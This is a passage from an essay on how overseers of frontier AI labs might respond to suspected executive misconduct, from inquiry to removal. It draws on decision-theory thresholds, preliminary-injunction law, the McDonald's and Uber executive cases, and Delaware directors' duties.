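| Reassignment | 10 | 0.4 | 40p − 10(1 − p) = 50p − 10 | 10/50, or 20% |
| Removal | 40 | 0.6 | 60p − 40(1 − p) = 100p − 40 | 40/100, or 40% |

A response can be better than doing nothing and still be worse than another response. At a probability of 50%, removal has an expected gain of 10, but reassignment has an expected gain of 15. To choose the response with the greatest expected gain, the overseers have to find the probabilities at which one response overtakes another.

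Inquiry beats inaction when p is above about 5%. Reassignment beats inquiry when 50p − 10 > 21p − 1, or when p is above about 31%. Removal beats reassignment when 100p − 40 > 50p − 10, or when p is above 60%.

Removal needs a probability above 60%, rather than 40%, because the overseers could choose reassignment instead. A mistaken removal does 30 more units of harm than a mistaken reassignment, while a justified removal prevents only 20 more, and 30 ÷ (30 + 20) is 60%. A board that considers only firing the chief executive or doing nothing will therefore fire people on too little evidence. The threshold rises as the milder options improve, so if reassignment prevented half the harm instead of 40%, removal would need a probability above 75%.

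The thresholds depend just as much on the other inputs. If the harm from a mistaken removal were set at 80 instead of 40, the threshold for choosing removal over reassignment would rise to about 78%. A larger M would lower every threshold, so catastrophic stakes need a separate calculation.

The example also favors removal by assuming that it does harm only if the charge is false. A sudden dismissal would cause some damage, such as months of confusion and the loss of loyal staff, even if the executive were guilty. Suppose every response did its full harm to the company whether or not the charge was true. Reassignment would then become a better choice than inquiry once the probability of guilt reached 45%, and removal would never become a better choice than reassignment, because it would always do 30 more harm and prevent at most 20 more. The truth is probably somewhere between these two cases.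 Before voting on a dismissal, directors should ask how much disruption it would cause even if they were right, and subtract that from the harm they expect to prevent.

### When an inquiry is worth the delay

The figure of 0.2 for an inquiry is shorthand. An inquiry may make people more careful while it lasts, but otherwise it prevents harm only through what the overseers do with its findings. Decision theorists use the term "value of information" for the benefit of learning something before making a choice. If no possible finding would change what the overseers do next, that value is zero and the findings can't justify the delay.

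Take the same executive, and suppose the overseers put the charge at 50%. If they had to choose now between reassignment and removal, they would choose reassignment, with its expected gain of 15. But they could spend a month on an inquiry first. Suppose the inquiry would turn up damaging documents 80% of the time if the charge is true, and documents that merely look damaging 10% of the time if it is false. If it found such documents, the probability would rise to 89%, and the overseers should remove the executive. If it found none, the probability would fall to 18%, and they should leave the executive in place. The expected gain from this plan is

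(0.5 × 0.8 × 60) − (0.5 × 0.1 × 40) = 24 − 2 = 22

The inquiry is therefore worth 7 units more than immediate reassignment, before subtracting the resources it uses and the harm that happens while it runs. That harm occurs only if the charge is true, and there is a 50% chance that it is. So if waiting a month would allow more than 14 extra units of harm when the charge is true, the overseers should reassign the executive at once.

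The same inquiry would be useless to overseers who were 95% sure, because even if it found nothing, the probability would fall only to 81% and they would still remove the executive. It would be of little use at 1%, since damaging documents would raise the probability to only about 7%, far too low for reassignment. Inquiries are most valuable when the overseers are unsure and the options differ a lot. Directors can check whether an inquiry is worthwhile by writing down beforehand which step they would take after each possible finding. If every finding leads to the same step, they should take that step now.

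Overseers can often act quickly and still take time to establish the facts. They can impose an interim measure, a temporary restriction that limits harm during the inquiry and involves no finding of fault. Hospitals do this when they suspend a doctor in an emergency, and courts have a large body of law on how much evidence such measures need.

### How courts act before the facts are settled

A preliminary injunction is a court order that requires or forbids something until the case is decided. Bray (2026) argues in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* that its main purpose is to preserve the court's options. If two people are fighting over a Vermeer and one is about to ship it abroad, the court has to act before it knows who owns it. For Bray, the decision depends mostly on the harm from doing nothing, the harm from acting, and the prospect of learning more as the case goes on. The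 strength of the claim matters because it affects how likely each irreparable harm is.

American federal courts give the claim a more independent role. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), they consider whether the person seeking an injunction is likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm without it, whether the balance of hardships favours that person, and whether the injunction is in the public interest. Irreparable harm is harm that the court could not later put right by awarding money or other means. In that case, an environmental group had sued to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training because it could injure marine mammals. According to Narodick (2015), the majority lifted the injunction because the lower court had required only a possibility of irreparable harm, not a likelihood, and because the need for realistic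 training outweighed even a real injury to marine life.

The decision left courts divided over whether they can still use a sliding scale. Before *Winter*, some courts let a very strong showing on one factor make up for a weaker showing on another. A federal district court order from Northern California in *Save Strawberry Canyon v. Department of Energy* describes the version used on the American west coast, which allowed an injunction when the irreparable injury was obvious even if the plaintiff's legal case was less certain. Brown and Fazio argue that *Winter* never ruled on this approach, because the lower court hadn't used it. Some appeals courts still weigh the factors against each other, while others treat each one as a separate requirement.

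In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court refused to give the federal labour board an easier test for injunctions than private parties face, according to Bloomberg Government's *Partisan Lines Emerge as Circuit Courts Tackle NLRB’s Power*. National Law Review's *The Starbucks Effect* (2026) reports that, as a result, an appeals court cancelled an injunction against a Michigan hospital in May 2026 because the board had not shown irreparable harm.

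The threshold formula is closer to a sliding scale. It has no minimum probability, so a large enough harm can justify acting on a weak claim. This makes sense when waiting would be much worse than acting, but it also rewards exaggeration. If describing a terrible outcome were enough, a plaintiff with almost no case could stop nearly anything. Separate hurdles prevent this, but they sometimes stop a court from acting even when a claim has a 40% chance of success and the damage would be permanent.

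For overseers, a sliding scale with a modest minimum seems better. A lab can usually make up for a release that is a few weeks late, but it can't take back a model once its weights (the numbers that make it work) are public. Overseers could therefore block the release of weights on a probability well below 50%, provided they can point to specific facts and not just a frightening scenario. On very slight evidence, they can also order the lab to preserve its emails and test logs, because the order burdens the lab very little and keeps a later inquiry possible. Overseers should also heed Bray's warning to judges against trying to prevent every interim harm. Some harm will happen during any inquiry, and a board that tries to eliminate it may end up imposing the whole penalty before the inquiry is finished.

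### Whether anyone can measure the costs

One objection to the formula is that nobody knows W or M. People certainly give unstable estimates of how bad each mistake would be. *Decision Theory Reasonable Doubt and Utility Erroneous Acquittals* reports that jurors' thresholds for conviction differed greatly depending on whether researchers asked how certain they needed to be or asked them to value the four possible outcomes of a vote. The jurors had apparently not decided whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or to acquit a guilty one.

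Setting a standard of proof by scoring the possible outcomes can easily go wrong. In *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), the legal scholar Laurence Tribe imagines a juror who scores convicting the guilty at 1, acquitting the innocent at 2/3, acquitting the guilty at 1/2 and convicting the innocent at 0. None of these scores looks absurd, but a juror who followed them would convict whenever the probability of guilt exceeded 4/7, or about 57%. Hardly anyone would accept that threshold in a criminal trial.

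Any standard of proof implies a comparison between the harms of the two possible mistakes, even if overseers never put numbers on them. If a board choosing between removing a lab's leaders and doing nothing insists on 95% certainty, it is acting as if a mistaken removal were 19 times as bad as the harm a justified one would prevent. The board may have good reasons for that judgment, but it should be aware that it is making it.

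Overseers can often decide using rough estimates. Suppose, in the worked example, that they are 70% sure of the charge but can't agree on the cost of a mistaken removal. Removal beats reassignment as long as that cost is below about 57, so they don't need to settle whether it is 30 or 50. If their estimates fall on both sides of 57, the decision depends on that cost, and they can focus their discussion on it. The formula is most useful for this kind of checking, and a board that treated its output as a verdict would be relying on figures it had largely made up.

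### Whether a person's rights should depend on expected value

Tribe's deeper objection is that a trial shouldn't treat the accused as a means of reducing social costs. Any system will convict some innocent people, but he sees a moral difference between accepting this and telling a particular defendant that the jury has measured its doubt and decided to take the risk. He thinks the process matters as well as the result, so a wrongful conviction is worse if the jury knowingly took that risk than if the trial was careful.

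Tribe also objects that in Kaplan's model the same person judges the evidence and decides how bad each mistake would be, so a juror who wants the accused to be guilty can bias both judgments. This criticism applies directly to boards, because directors who have fallen out with a chief executive could easily overestimate the danger and underestimate the harm of a dismissal without noticing. Tribe would rather have lawmakers set the standard for all cases, and he is somewhat more hopeful about using mathematics to write rules than to decide individual trials. Boards can follow this advice by choosing their thresholds before anyone is accused, much as researchers fix the statistical stopping rules for a clinical trial in advance.

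Later writers have tried to build rights into the formula. Günther counts only whether the verdict is just and how severe an undeserved punishment would be, and gives no weight to social benefits such as deterring other criminals. If a wrongful conviction is s times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is s ÷ (s + 1). Since some undeserved punishment is always worse than none, s is greater than 1 and the threshold always exceeds 50%. This avoids a problem with the ordinary formula, under which a judge may have to convict someone who is probably innocent. His result depends on treating a correct conviction and a correct acquittal as equally good, which several of Kaplan's critics dispute.

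The objection is much weaker against overseers than against criminal courts, because nobody has a right to run a frontier lab. Executives hold power over other people's safety, and overseers may take it back without punishing anyone. It would be strange to make the public bear a 40% chance of serious harm so that one person could keep a particular job. But dismissal for dishonesty also damages the executive's reputation, which does resemble punishment. A reasonable compromise is to use the formula for decisions about authority and a fixed minimum probability for accusations. Overseers could limit an executive's powers at a probability of 35% and truthfully tell the public that they had made no finding. They shouldn't announce that the executive lied unless they think it clearly more likely than not and have heard the executive's side.

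### Whether overseers can judge small probabilities

The threshold for an inquiry in the worked example was about 5%, and few people can reliably tell 3% from 8%. Judges doubt that they could do much better. In *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026), the full Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a method from one of its earlier decisions. That decision had suggested multiplying a plaintiff's chances on each independent issue, so that a 75% chance on each of five issues would leave only a 24% chance of winning overall. The full court saw little value in asking whether a chance was 75% or 80%, and noted that the earlier decision had not explained what made issues independent.

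Intuition can also mislead. In an example of Tribe's that would surprise many people, three independent pieces of evidence that would each raise a suspicion from 1% to 10% together raise it to more than 93%. But he also shows that a calculation can mislead by leaving out what is hard to quantify. In one example, a palm print on a murder weapon seems to make the defendant's involvement 99.7% likely. The figure drops to about 75% after the calculation includes a 10% chance that someone planted the print and a 10% chance that the real killer would have left no such print. Overseers face the same danger when they read in a test report that a model refused 99.7% of harmful requests. The precise number can easily distract them from the vaguer possibility that the lab chose easy requests.

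Small misjudgments near a threshold do little damage because the two options there are almost equally good. Overseers who open an inquiry at 3% lose only 0.37 on average, on a scale where the harm is 100. If they choose removal at 55% when they should have waited for 60%, they lose 2.5. The large losses come from being far off, such as treating a 10% suspicion as a near certainty. When the possible harm is enormous, though, even the difference between 0.1% and 1% can matter a great deal, and people are particularly bad at judging probabilities that small.

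Overseers can rely less on their intuition about small probabilities if specific events trigger their least disruptive responses. For instance, they might agree to open an inquiry whenever a lab skips a required test without recording a reason, or when two directors receive conflicting written assurances. They could draw up the list of events before any dispute and revise it as they learn more.

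## The responses available, from inquiry to removal

Overseers who are suspicious of a lab's leaders have many options between doing nothing and firing them. These options require different amounts of evidence because they differ in how much harm they do if the suspicion is wrong and in how easily overseers can reverse them.

| Response | Cost if the suspicion is wrong | How easily overseers can reverse it | Evidence it fairly requires |
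|---|---|---|---|
| Private questions and document requests | A few hours of staff time | Completely | None |
| Independent investigation | Legal fees, distraction, rumours | They can close it, but people will remember it | Specific facts that need explaining |
| Added directors, observers or monitors | Slower decisions, less candid meetings | Easily for observers and monitors, less so for directors | A gap in the board's information or independence |
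| Limits on authority | Late releases, occasional deadlock | Within a day | A credible report of poor judgment or of something the board should have heard |
| Reassignment | Lost expertise, a damaged career | With difficulty once a successor has settled in | A substantial chance, perhaps below half, that the person is unfit for a particular duty |
| Paid leave or suspension | Weeks without a leader, public suspicion | Quickly on paper, slowly for the person's reputation | A serious allegation with specific support, and a reason the executive can't stay in post meanwhile |
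| Removal | Resignations, lawsuits, lost authority for the board | Rarely | A charge that is clearly more likely than not, after the executive has answered it |

The table lists the responses roughly from mild to severe, but the order is debatable. A suspension removes all of an executive's authority for a few weeks, while a reassignment permanently removes some of it. A board could reasonably suspend someone for three weeks on evidence too weak to justify a permanent reassignment.

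### Questions and document requests

Directors need no evidence to ask a question. An honest executive would need perhaps an hour to tell them which required tests the staff skipped on the latest model and who approved that. Directors should ask in writing, request the test logs along with any summary, and put the same question to someone else who would know. If the two answers disagree, the board finds that out before accusing anyone.

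An executive can defeat a request for information by answering slowly, answering a slightly different question, or burying the useful page among thousands of others. A deadline and a list of named documents make this harder.

Even a false answer is useful, because someone can later check it. In October 2019, lawyers for McDonald's asked its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, whether he had ever had a physical sexual relationship with an employee. He said no. According to *McDonald's Clawback Suit Against Former CEO* (Spector, Bell and Gartland, 2020), that denial became central to the fraud claim the company brought ten months later. If nobody had asked, McDonald's would have had to make the weaker argument that he should have volunteered the information.

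### What makes an investigation credible

When the answers are inconsistent or implausible, overseers can appoint people from outside the leadership to collect documents, interview staff and report back. The investigation needs a specific fact to start from, such as a missing test log, but it can be justified even if the charge is quite unlikely to be true (a chance of about 5% was enough in the earlier worked example). The investigation's value depends on how well the board sets it up, and McDonald's and Uber set up theirs very differently.

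*In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Laster, 2023), a Delaware judge's opinion in a suit against the company's directors, recounts the stockholders' allegations about the dismissal of the chief executive, Easterbrook. On 17 October 2019, the board learned that he was in a prohibited relationship with an employee. The next day it ordered outside lawyers to investigate. They questioned Easterbrook and the employee, accepted his word that there had been no other such relationships, and never searched his company email account. They reported on 26 October. On 1 November, the board approved his dismissal with a package that the company valued at about $47.5 million.

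In July 2020, an anonymous report alleged a relationship with a different employee, and this time McDonald's investigated thoroughly. It found that Easterbrook had sexual relationships with at least three other employees in 2018 and 2019, and had used his company email account to send dozens of explicit photographs and videos. He had also granted one of these employees stock worth hundreds of thousands of dollars shortly after their first sexual encounter. He had deleted emails from his phone but, as Spector and colleagues explain, he didn't know the company's servers still had copies.

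Accounts conflict over whether the lawyers in the original inquiry searched Easterbrook's devices. The stockholders alleged that they searched none. But Joseph Slights, the judge who allowed the company's own suit against Easterbrook to go ahead, said that Easterbrook had handed over his phone and that the search "revealed nothing", according to Nation's Restaurant News. If Slights was right, the lawyers did more than the stockholders alleged, but they relied on a phone that Easterbrook had been able to delete evidence from. ABA Journal's *McDonald's investor suit alleges Morgan Lewis rushed probe of then-CEO* reports that investors blamed the law firm for failing to collect his emails.

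Uber's inquiry was much larger. On 19 February 2017, Susan Fowler, a former engineer, published a blog post alleging harassment, discrimination and retaliation at the company. The next day, Uber hired the law firm Covington & Burling, with former U.S. attorney general Eric Holder as one of the two lead lawyers. Covington & Burling (2017) describes over 200 interviews, searches of databases holding more than 3 million documents, and anonymous online focus groups with employees. The work took nearly four months, compared with eight days at McDonald's.

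Investigators should answer to people with little to lose from the findings. Uber's board moved towards this on 1 March, when it created a special committee to oversee the lawyers the company had hired. But according to Fortune's *Uber Co-Founder Travis Kalanick Resigns as CEO Under Investor Pressure* (2017), one director, Arianna Huffington, told reporters that same month that the board had full confidence in the chief executive, Travis Kalanick. An employee deciding whether to talk to the lawyers could easily have concluded that the board had made up its mind. At a lab, the committee in charge should also control the investigators' budget and avoid hiring any firm that depends on the lab for much of its income.

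The scope of an inquiry can determine its result. Uber's committee set three questions, all about the workplace. Fortune's *A Major Uber Investor Just Sued to Remove Travis Kalanick* (2017) reports that the letter from investors who later pressed Kalanick to resign also cited a trade secrets lawsuit from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, and Uber's use of a tool called Greyball to deceive officials trying to catch lawbreaking drivers. Covington could have answered its three questions perfectly without examining either subject. A lab's board would do better to build the scope around a charge, such as misleading the safety committee about a particular model, and let the investigators ask to widen it if they find something worse.

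An inquiry at a frontier lab needs technical investigators as well as lawyers, because lawyers are good at establishing who said what to whom but usually can't tell whether a skipped test mattered. The technical investigators need the original logs and the model itself, including versions without the usual safeguards, and they should list in their report anything the lab refused to show them.

Investigators should secure the records before they question anyone. On the overseers' instructions, someone in the lab's security team has to turn off automatic deletion and copy mailboxes, chat histories and test logs, without telling the executive under investigation. Few directors would know whom to call for this, so they should find out before an inquiry is needed.

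The accused executive should get to reply, but probably only after investigators have examined the records. McDonald's lawyers had nothing to compare Easterbrook's denial with. If they had read his emails first, they could have asked him about particular messages. A fair procedure would then show the executive the draft findings, with informants' names removed, and allow a fixed time to answer. This also protects the investigators from embarrassing mistakes.

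Publishing findings is difficult because it can hurt the people who came forward. Uber released all of Covington's recommendations but withheld the full report to protect complainants' privacy, according to DW's *Uber boss Kalanick steps down for a while*. Readers therefore learned that the lawyers wanted to reduce Kalanick's power, but they did not see the lawyers' evidence. McDonald's announced only that Easterbrook had broken company policy and shown poor judgment. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission later found that the company should also have told investors that it had used its discretion to classify the dismissal as "without cause".

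A lab also has reason to keep detailed findings secret, since they might teach readers how to defeat a safeguard. It could still publish the charge, the methods, any refusals of access and the conclusion on each point. If the board promises this at the outset, it will be harder for it to suppress an unwelcome result. The board should also keep proper minutes. The McDonald's board wrote no formal minutes of its meetings on 18 and 26 October, and stockholders later treated their absence as suspicious.

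### Do added members correct anything?

A board that recognises it lacks information or independence can respond by adding people, even if it doesn't suspect anyone of wrongdoing. A new director gets a vote, while an observer attends meetings and reads the papers but can't vote. An embedded monitor works inside the lab, sees test results as they arrive, and reports to the overseers rather than to the chief executive.

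Covington recommended several changes of this kind at Uber, including more independent directors, an independent chair and a committee to oversee ethics and culture. It also suggested letting compliance staff take serious matters to the board's audit committee without going through management. That may have been its most useful suggestion, because it would have given directors a source of information that Kalanick didn't control.

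The argument for adding people is that many bad leaders are overconfident or disorganised rather than dishonest, and scrutiny improves them. The lab keeps an able executive, and the board hears about a dropped test the same week instead of reading a tidy summary three months later. Newcomers also have no earlier decisions to defend, and one extra vote can break the deadlock on an evenly split board.

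The main argument against new appointments is that they take time. A board has to find candidates, check their conflicts of interest and wait while they learn how the lab works. A lab that releases a model every few months might release one or two in the meantime, and directors who would rather avoid a confrontation have a respectable excuse for waiting. New appointments also reassure outsiders whether or not anything changes. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, tried to prevent this by writing that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised the company's safety practices.

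An executive can make things worse by choosing the newcomers, or by moving the real discussions into chats that the monitor can't see. Staff may also become guarded around a monitor, although some will be relieved to have someone to confide in.

The Uber case is inconclusive because Kalanick resigned nine days after the board adopted the recommendations, so nobody found out how he would have behaved under them. Whether new appointments help probably depends on what the board is missing. If directors don't know whether staff skip tests, a monitor can tell them. If they already have the log and a message from the chief executive ordering the team to skip the test, adding another director mainly causes delay, unless the existing members are deadlocked. Boards can avoid using appointments as an excuse for delay by writing down what the newcomers are supposed to find out and setting a date to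 decide with or without them. If a release is due before that date, they should restrict the release too.

### Limits on authority and reassignment

A limit on authority lets an executive keep the job but not act alone. At a frontier lab, the obvious version is to require another named person's approval before the chief executive can release a model. This works only if the second person sees the same test results and doesn't depend on the chief executive for a job or a bonus. It causes some delay and an occasional deadlock that the board has to resolve. It also gives the board a written record of every disagreement, which may be better evidence about the executive's judgment than anything an inquiry would find.

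A determined executive could get around a rule that covers only "release" by calling the model a preview, offering it to a few business customers, or using it only internally, where it might still do serious damage. The rule should therefore cover any use beyond the team that tests the model. The executive could also hand over the full test results the night before the launch, then complain that the signer is delaying it. The board can prevent that by setting a minimum review period that starts when the signer has the complete file.

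Covington's first recommendation at Uber was that the board consider limiting Kalanick's authority by giving some of his responsibilities to other senior managers. This included hiring a chief operating officer as a "full partner" with a clearly separate role. But the board voted to share out his power while half the senior posts that would obviously have taken it on were vacant. When Kalanick resigned, Uber had no chief operating officer, chief financial officer or general counsel. If a lab's board wants to require a second signature, it should have someone ready to sign.

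Reassignment goes further and removes the executive from a whole class of decisions. It suits an executive who is capable but has misused one particular power. McDonald's had such a case in David Fairhurst, its head of human resources. In November 2018, he pulled an employee onto his lap at a company party in front of more than 30 colleagues, and the investigation found an earlier incident from 2016. Easterbrook, a close friend of his, proposed that Fairhurst give up half of his target bonus for the year and sign an agreement about his conduct. A board committee agreed. Fairhurst stayed in charge of the department that handled harassment complaints, and the board fired him for cause a year later, after learning of another incident.

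The penalty punished him without taking away any of his opportunities. Moving him to another job would at least have protected the people who needed to complain about him, though perhaps not his next colleagues. It also seems unwise to let a friend of the accused propose the sanction. The closest equivalent at a lab would be an executive who hid test results and lost a bonus but kept control of testing.

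Reassigning an executive can fail without the board noticing, because former deputies may keep asking their old boss for instructions. The board therefore needs to change reporting lines and system access along with the job title. Reassignment also gets harder to reverse each month, as the successor hires people and makes plans. Some executives will quit when reassigned, and the lab then suffers much of the harm of a removal without having decided on one.

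### Leave and suspension

Overseers can suspend an executive by imposing paid leave, during which the executive keeps the salary and usually the title but stops exercising authority. Suspension works best as an interim measure while investigators establish the facts. It can also help the investigation, because people speak more freely when the boss is away, and a deputy who takes over the files may notice what is missing.

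A leave can be ambiguous, as Travis Kalanick's at Uber was. The board unanimously adopted Covington's recommendations on 11 June 2017. Fortune's *Uber CEO Travis Kalanick Will Take Indefinite Leave of Absence* (2017) reports that two days later he told employees he would take time away to grieve for his mother, who had recently died. He also spoke of working on his leadership. Huffington said the decision was solely his. If so, the board hadn't overridden him, and he could presumably have decided to come back. He set no end date, and the 14 people who had reported to him ran the company. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, thought that Uber could not credibly promise to change while its chief executive was "hovering in the wings".

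For a suspension to be useful, the overseers would need to impose it in writing, appoint a temporary replacement, cut off the executive's access to systems, forbid the executive from instructing staff, and set a date for deciding what happens next. Without these terms, the executive can keep running the lab remotely. Even with them, the executive may use the time to persuade employees and investors that the board is acting irrationally.

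Suspending an executive during an inquiry requires specific support for a serious allegation and evidence that the executive can't stay at work in the meantime, for example because they control the records or could approve a dangerous release next week. A serious allegation about an old event, with the documents already safe, may justify an investigation without a suspension. Suspension harms the executive's reputation even when the board insists that it has found nothing, because most people hear "suspended" and assume the worst.

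### Removal

A week into Kalanick's leave, on 20 June 2017, five investors delivered a letter asking him to resign, and he agreed, though he kept his seat on the board. One of the five was Benchmark, a venture capital firm whose partner Bill Gurley sat on Uber's board and had led the effort. The five held 25% of the shares and 40% of the votes, according to PhoneArena's *Uber founder Kalanick resigns after getting pressured by five major stockholders*. Because they lacked a majority, they had to persuade him to go. Covington's four-month inquiry had recommended reducing his authority, and the board had endorsed it in full, but the investors, who had money at risk, wanted him to resign and achieved that within days.

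A board can dismiss an executive for cause only if it finds misconduct of a kind listed in the contract or severance plan. The executive then usually loses severance pay and may sue. To dismiss without cause, the board only has to decide that the executive should go, but it pays severance. The McDonald's board dismissed its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, without cause. According to its minutes, it wanted to minimise disruption and wasn't sure it would win if he challenged a dismissal for cause. A group of union pension funds was outraged, because he had admitted breaking an explicit rule. The judge in the stockholders' suit left the choice to the directors' business judgment.

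Dismissal without cause lets a frontier lab's overseers remove a chief executive they are fairly sure they can no longer rely on, without having to prove a lie. The public's safety depends much more on who approves the next model than on whether the departing executive keeps some stock. But a large payment to someone who may have misled the board sets a poor example for the successor, and employees will ask what the payment was for.

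McDonald's was able to repair part of its mistake because the severance plan let it demand its money back if it determined "at any time" that Easterbrook had done something while employed that would have justified dismissal for cause. The company sued on 10 August 2020. McDonald's (2021) announced a settlement in December 2021 under which he returned stock and cash then worth over $105 million and apologised. The SEC (2023) later imposed a $400,000 penalty and barred him for five years from serving as an officer or director of a public company. He consented without admitting or denying its findings.

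Labs could put the same clause in their executives' contracts and define cause to include knowingly misleading overseers about safety, though the clause would recover only money. Spector and colleagues advise companies to re-examine their definitions of cause, and directors will find that much easier before they have a particular executive in mind.

The McDonald's board also stopped investigating once Easterbrook had left, and for more than eight months it didn't know about the other relationships or the stock grant. If a lab dismisses its chief executive over one skipped test and ends its investigation there, it may never discover that staff skipped the same test on two models that customers are still using. The investigation should continue after the removal, and the severance agreement should require the departing executive to cooperate.

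### When a mild step warns its target

The mildest response is not always the right one to start with, because almost any of the milder responses tells the executive that the overseers are suspicious. An honest executive will normally just explain, but a dishonest one can use the warning to delete messages, identify and retaliate against whoever complained, or change who sits on the board.

Deleting evidence can make a clean result nearly meaningless. In the earlier worked example, an inquiry had an 80% chance of catching a guilty executive, so finding nothing lowered the probability of guilt from 50% to 18%. If a warning gives the executive time to delete enough evidence to cut that chance to 30%, finding nothing lowers the probability of guilt only to about 44%. After a month of work, the overseers are almost as unsure as when they started, but they may still feel reassured.

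Travis Kalanick still controlled seats on Uber's board after he resigned as chief executive. He had gained control of three seats in 2016, according to IBTimes UK's *Uber's ex-CEO Travis Kalanick appoints two new members to the board*, and he took one himself after resigning. On 10 August 2017, Benchmark sued, alleging that he had obtained the seats by fraud to keep his influence if he lost his job. It also asked the court to temporarily bar him from filling the other two. His lawyers replied that such an order would "silence and sideline" him and give Benchmark most of what it wanted before any trial, Fortune (2017) reported.

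On 29 September, Kalanick filled both open seats on Uber's board, appointing Ursula Burns and John Thain, former chief executives of Xerox and Merrill Lynch. Lincoln Daily News' *Uber's Kalanick reignites power struggle* (2017) quotes him as saying he acted "in light of a recent board proposal to dramatically restructure the board". The directors were about to consider cutting his voting power, and Fortune (2017) reported that the two newcomers would be able to vote at the meeting the following Tuesday. Directors disagreed about whether he had the right to appoint them. People of their standing might well vote against the man who chose them, but the board had still left him two seats to fill, and he had learned of the proposal in time to fill them.

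How exposed a frontier lab is depends on who controls its board. Anthropic's trustees would be wise to fill any vacant seat they have the right to fill before the directors they have chosen start asking difficult questions. At Meta, a warning gives the controlling founder time to replace the directors who are asking questions, and those directors can do little in advance to prevent this.

Before alerting the executive, overseers can copy the records, read the company's founding documents to see who can change the board, and ask outside evaluators for their own copies of what they sent the lab. If those steps protect the evidence and the board, the overseers can follow the usual order and question the executive before taking stronger action. If they don't, a short suspension may have to come first, with the questions following an hour later. Suspending first is fair only if the suspension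 is short and the overseers can name what they fear the executive would do in the meantime. It is not enough that the executive might be angry, but it probably is enough that the executive can delete the test logs and the next release is on Friday.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Overseers who plan in private hear only one side, when a five-minute conversation might have resolved the concern. If they then act suddenly, as OpenAI's board did in 2023, employees and investors learn of the decision before hearing any of the reasons. If an honest executive discovers that directors spent two months copying mailboxes, both that executive and the others will find it hard to trust the directors again. A few days is usually long enough to secure records. A board that wants to stay quiet for longer should have to vote again and record why.

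## What company law asks of directors who see warning signs

Once directors have secured the records, they need to know what the law allows them to do and whether it requires them to act. For Anthropic and OpenAI, this depends mainly on the law of Delaware, the US state where both companies are incorporated. Delaware judges rarely question a decision that directors made carefully and honestly, including a decision to dismiss a chief executive. They also rarely hold directors liable for failing to act, unless the directors knew they were neglecting their job.

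### Decisions that judges leave to the board

The business judgment rule is a presumption that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. A stockholder who sues over a decision has to overcome that presumption, for example by showing that the directors stood to gain personally or barely looked into the matter. Otherwise the judge won't consider whether the decision was wise. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) concludes that the rule remains strong, citing several recent opinions.

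The rule protects directors even when a dismissal is expensive. In 1996 Disney dismissed its president, Michael Ovitz, without cause after 14 months, and he left with severance worth about $130 million. Stockholders sued. The trial judge criticised how Disney had handled the matter but found that nobody had breached a duty, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld that finding in 2006.

*Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) is the classic example of directors who lost the rule's protection. Jerome Van Gorkom, chief executive of the railcar leasing company Trans Union, had offered to sell it to an investor for $55 a share. His directors approved the sale in September 1980 at a two-hour meeting called on a day's notice. They listened to him for 20 minutes and had no valuation study or copy of the merger agreement. The directors were experienced, and the price was far above the stock's market price of about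 $38. But the Delaware Supreme Court held by three votes to two that they had been grossly negligent, partly because they never asked how he had arrived at $55.

The court objected to how little the directors had looked into the sale, and it would judge the dismissal of a lab's chief executive in the same way. If directors read one memo, questioned nobody and voted ten minutes later, they would be in a weak position even if the memo was accurate. Reading the original messages, hearing two witnesses and taking advice would probably protect them, even if they thought the charge against the executive was only 40% likely to be true.

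Careless decisions now seldom cost directors money. The year after *Van Gorkom*, Delaware began letting companies adopt a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies have one.

### The duty of oversight

The duty of oversight deals with the harm directors can do by never making a decision, which the business judgment rule doesn't cover. The duty is usually named for Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million after the government accused its employees of paying doctors to refer patients. Stockholders sued the directors on the company's behalf. Judge William Allen approved a settlement of that suit in 1996 and wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them information about whether the company is obeying the law. He thought Caremark's directors had probably done so, and that only a sustained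 or systematic failure would make a board liable.

In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court settled when directors are liable for failures of oversight. They must knowingly fail in their duty, either by setting up no reporting system at all or by consciously failing to monitor the one they have, which includes knowingly ignoring a red flag. The case concerned AmSouth, a bank that had to pay $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions, according to Quimbee's *Stone v. Ritter*. The directors won because they had set up a reasonable compliance programme, even though employees didn't follow it.

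Caremark's stockholders had complained of a lack of care, but the court in *Stone* put oversight failures under the duty of loyalty, according to Morris James, a Delaware law firm. Charter clauses can excuse directors for carelessness but not for disloyalty, so a director who deliberately neglects oversight "cannot hide behind an exculpatory charter provision", according to The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026).

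For years, hardly any of these claims survived a motion to dismiss. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about Blue Bell, made them more plausible. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) recounts how a listeria outbreak in the plants of Blue Bell, which made only ice cream, killed three people and forced the company to recall all its products. Tests had found listeria in the plants well before the recall. Managers knew, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about such results.

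The company replied that government inspectors visited its plants and that managers discussed operations with the board. The court wasn't satisfied, because neither fact showed that the directors had tried to stay informed about the one risk that could destroy the business. A lab's board would be unwise to rely on a government institute's tests instead of its own reports.

### What Boeing's board did not ask

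Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The model had been in service for less than 18 months. Its MCAS software, which could push the nose down automatically, had acted on a faulty reading from a single sensor. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed for much the same reason, killing 157 people.

Boeing stockholders used the company's minutes and emails to reconstruct what the directors had done in between. In September 2021 Morgan Zurn, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, let their claim against the board go ahead. At that stage she had to take their detailed allegations as true, and no trial tested them.

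According to the stockholders, before the crashes the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and safety was not a regular item on its agenda. The board had no channel for receiving employees' safety complaints, and managers raised the subject only when they chose to.

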